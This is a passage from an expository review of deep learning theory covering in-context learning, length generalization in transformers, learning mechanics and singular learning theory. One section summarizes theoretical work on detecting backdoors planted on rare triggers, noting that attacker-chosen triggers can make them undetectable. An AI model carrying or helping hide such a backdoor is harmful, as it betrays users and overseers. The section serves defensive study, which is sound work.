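The case study of in-context learning is a proof that starts from an ideal predictor for a mixture of hidden Markov models. This predictor learns from the examples in its prompt. Swapping its two most likely answers after prompts with $k$ examples removes this ability for those prompts. If such prompts made up $10^{-k}$ of the text, the swap would raise the loss by only $1.76\times10^{-k}$ nats with the probabilities used above. With enough examples in the prompt, the increase falls below any given tolerance. Low loss therefore does not guarantee in-context learning. The proof gives no reason to expect that training would produce the altered predictor.

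Two models that compute the same function can also respond differently to fine-tuning. For example, a network with weights $u$ and $v$ that outputs $uvx$ computes the same function at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Its neural tangent kernel is $(u^2+v^2)xx'$, so with the same learning rate, the first gradient step changes the output about 50 times more in the second case. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers with equal pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. Those transformers may have computed different functions, which could explain part of the difference.

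Learning theorists can respond by adding an inductive bias, as Reizinger and colleagues recommend. The bias acts like a prior over the models with equal loss. For example, a soft preference for compressible functions would favour model A if the shortest description of model B were that of A plus an exception. Explaining behaviour by a bias is informative only if we specify the bias before we observe the behaviour, because otherwise we could explain any extrapolation by positing a bias toward it.

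### Length generalization as a test

Strings longer than any in the training data are a good test of such a bias. Many functions agree on all short strings but differ on longer ones, so the training loss cannot distinguish between them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) predicts which tasks a transformer will still solve when inputs get longer.

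Their prediction uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out on inputs of any length. Each line of a program computes either a yes-no value or a whole number at every position. A yes-no line can check which token is at the position, apply AND or NOT to earlier lines, or compare two numbers. A line that computes a number can count the positions so far at which an earlier line is "yes", add or subtract numbers, or choose between two numbers. The program accepts a string if its last yes-no line is "yes" at the last position.

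The following program checks whether brackets are balanced, applied here to the string "())(".

| Line | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of "yes" values so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal counts, and no "yes" so far? | no | yes | no | no |

The program rejects the string because the last entry is "no". An attention head that attends equally to all earlier positions computes the share of those positions that hold opening brackets, and comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing two counts. Huang and colleagues also let a program use periodic information, such as whether a position is even, and local information, such as which token came just before.

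They prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each context length $n$, the learner picks a transformer that reproduces the target on all inputs of length up to $n/2$ and has a nearly minimal complexity penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and any attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for all large enough $n$ the chosen transformer matches the target on every input of length up to $n$.

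The penalty keeps the number of possible algorithms finite, and each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once $n/2$ exceeds all these lengths, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem does not estimate how large $n$ must be. Henry and colleagues later estimated a similar critical length for transformers without position vectors, and it was astronomically large for models of realistic size. Ordinary training has no such penalty, though Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization keeps the position term small in wide networks.

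Some simple tasks have no C-RASP program. A program can count the 1s in a string, but it cannot compute whether the count is odd, and it cannot copy arbitrary strings. In the transformers that the theorem covers, the second half of an input can receive only on the order of $\log n$ bits about the first half, and copying $n$ random bits requires all $n$. But if no token repeats, a model can copy by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and writing the token that followed it.

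Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. As predicted, the models could copy longer strings without repeated tokens but had difficulty when tokens repeated. The researchers also used a benchmark of 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that no programs exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right at every position, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

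These results are strong evidence for the prediction, with two reservations. Bhattamishra and colleagues had published results on the same languages in 2020, so the test was not blind. Huang and colleagues also chose the training settings by checking performance on lengths up to 100, which gave the models some help with inputs longer than those in training.

One of the four failures also distinguishes C-RASP from the low-sensitivity hypothesis. The language contains the strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. In a random string, changing a symbol can affect membership only at the last a or b and at the e's after it, which is 1.5 positions on average, regardless of the string's length. Average sensitivity therefore does not predict the failure. C-RASP predicts it because a program can look back a fixed distance or count over the whole string, but cannot find the most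 recent a or b when arbitrarily many e's may follow it.

The theorem assumes that the learner has seen every short input. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) calculate how many random examples suffice to learn a C-RASP program. Their learner draws weights at random from $Q$ allowed values until they fit the training data, much like one that Henry and colleagues studied. Fixing only some of a wide transformer's weights is enough to make it compute the same function as a narrow one, so $O(Lw\log Q/\varepsilon)$ examples suffice for a given program, where $w$ is the wide transformer's width. Counting all the weights would give $w^2$ in place of $w$.

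If we ignore a small unspecified constant, the formula fixes about 650,000 of 42 million weights for Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' version of the bracket program in a transformer with seven layers, width 1,000 and 16-bit weights. The bound then requires about 144 million examples for an error below 5%, instead of 9.3 billion. That is still more than there are different strings of up to 26 brackets. Like other PAC bounds, this one does not cover strings longer than those in training. The researchers report no experiments and call their bounds preliminary.

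### Detecting a rare planted behaviour

Someone may also deliberately choose how a model behaves on rare inputs. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour on a secret trigger and leaves it almost unchanged on other inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can detect the trigger as the model receives it.

An attacker chooses an input distribution and a yes-no function $f$ from a class of VC dimension $d$. Chance then picks a trigger from the distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function $f^*$ from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and must tell which. With unlimited computation, the best success probability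 that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right).$$

The defender uses the function's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious one. With $d=23$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, a sample of 100,000 inputs has at most a 10% chance of including one on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. If the sample includes no such input, a classical prediction method gets the original answer wrong with probability at most $23/100{,}000$, averaged over triggers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, the defender is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

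Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect by this method, because they corrupt fewer of the defender's samples. Shattering limits detection. If the inputs are uniform over $d$ shattered points, the attacker can reverse the answer on the trigger alone, so $\varepsilon=1/d$. Every labeling of these points belongs to the class, so the other answers don't help the defender recognize the changed one.

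For the model with seven billion 16-bit weights, the upper limit on the VC dimension was $1.1\times10^{11}$. If we ignore constants and use that limit, the theorem guarantees detection only when the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in 100 billion. The guarantee also requires a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. Detection is harder when the defender has limited computation. Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender works for all polynomial-size circuits.

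### Learning mechanics

Two research programmes try to explain which solutions training finds, one by studying the training process and the other by studying the geometry of the loss. Simon and colleagues call the first learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. They aim to predict average behaviour and summary statistics of training instead of proving worst-case bounds. They agree with the statistical view that networks are biased toward simple functions, but argue that explaining how this bias arises requires a theory of the training process.

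Gradient descent on the full training set behaves roughly like continuous descent with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss, and the strength of this penalty depends on the learning rate. The penalty favours flatter solutions among those with equal loss. Researchers have not fully extended this result to the stochastic and adaptive optimizers used for language models.

The best-known practical result is μP, a way of scaling a network's weights that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as the network gets wider. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls with width. With μP, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. μP is derived from the infinite-width limit in which features still change, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this limit does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

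They also cite evidence that different networks often learn similar solutions. Image generators with different architectures, for instance, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This suggests that non-identifiability may matter less in practice than in theory. But the noise comes from the distribution used in training, so the experiment does not test rare or unfamiliar inputs.

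*Quick Paper Review* (2026) objects that the programme has produced little of practical use beyond such scaling rules, which engineers could also find by experiment or from simple models. It also says that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit and leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal workings of trained networks. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly withdrew the criticism and credited the work behind μP with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still considered it far from established that any theory will explain why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

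### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that violate an assumption of classical statistics, as neural networks do. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that many standard theorems require every change in a model's parameters to change its predictions. In the network $uvx$, doubling $u$ and halving $v$ leaves the predictions unchanged. Murfet argues that such directions in parameter space matter because their number and kind differ between solutions.

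The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures this. In simple cases it is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Near $uv=1$ the loss of the two-weight network rises in only one direction, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$, whereas a classical model with two parameters has $\lambda=1$. A Bayesian learner with $m$ examples prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

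$$m\ell+\lambda\ln m,$$

where $\ell$ is the lowest average loss in the region and we leave out smaller terms.

If two regions have equal loss and coefficients $\lambda$ of 2 and 5, then after 1,000 examples the first has $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, times the posterior probability of the second. The posterior can therefore favour one solution over another even when their losses are equal. If the second region's loss is 0.01 lower, the posterior switches to favouring it at about 2,300 examples. Murfet describes such jumps between kinds of solution as the main lesson of the theory. The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner's excess error falls as $\lambda/m$, where $m$ is the number of examples, so a model with many parameters can generalize well if $\lambda$ is small.

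Murfet and colleagues looked for similar changes in a transformer with three million weights. They found four or five stages of training that were mostly invisible in the loss curve but appeared in estimates of $\lambda$. The estimates are accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known. No one knows the true values for language models, so Murfet trusts changes in the estimates more than the numbers themselves.

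The theory describes Bayesian learning, and Murfet acknowledges that its relation to gradient descent is unresolved. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that with finite data, the theory's approximation errors can be very large for networks with many weights.

Joar Skalse raises a more basic objection in *my criticism of singular learning theory* (2023). The coefficient depends on how the weights represent functions, so one can design a model in which an intuitively complicated function has a lower coefficient than a simple one. Under the theory, a Bayesian learner will then prefer the complicated function. A defender of the theory replied that it comes close to explaining how models with very many parameters can generalize, but not why neural networks in particular do. The defender thinks the theory reduces that question to why networks trained on natural data have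 low coefficients, which remains unanswered.
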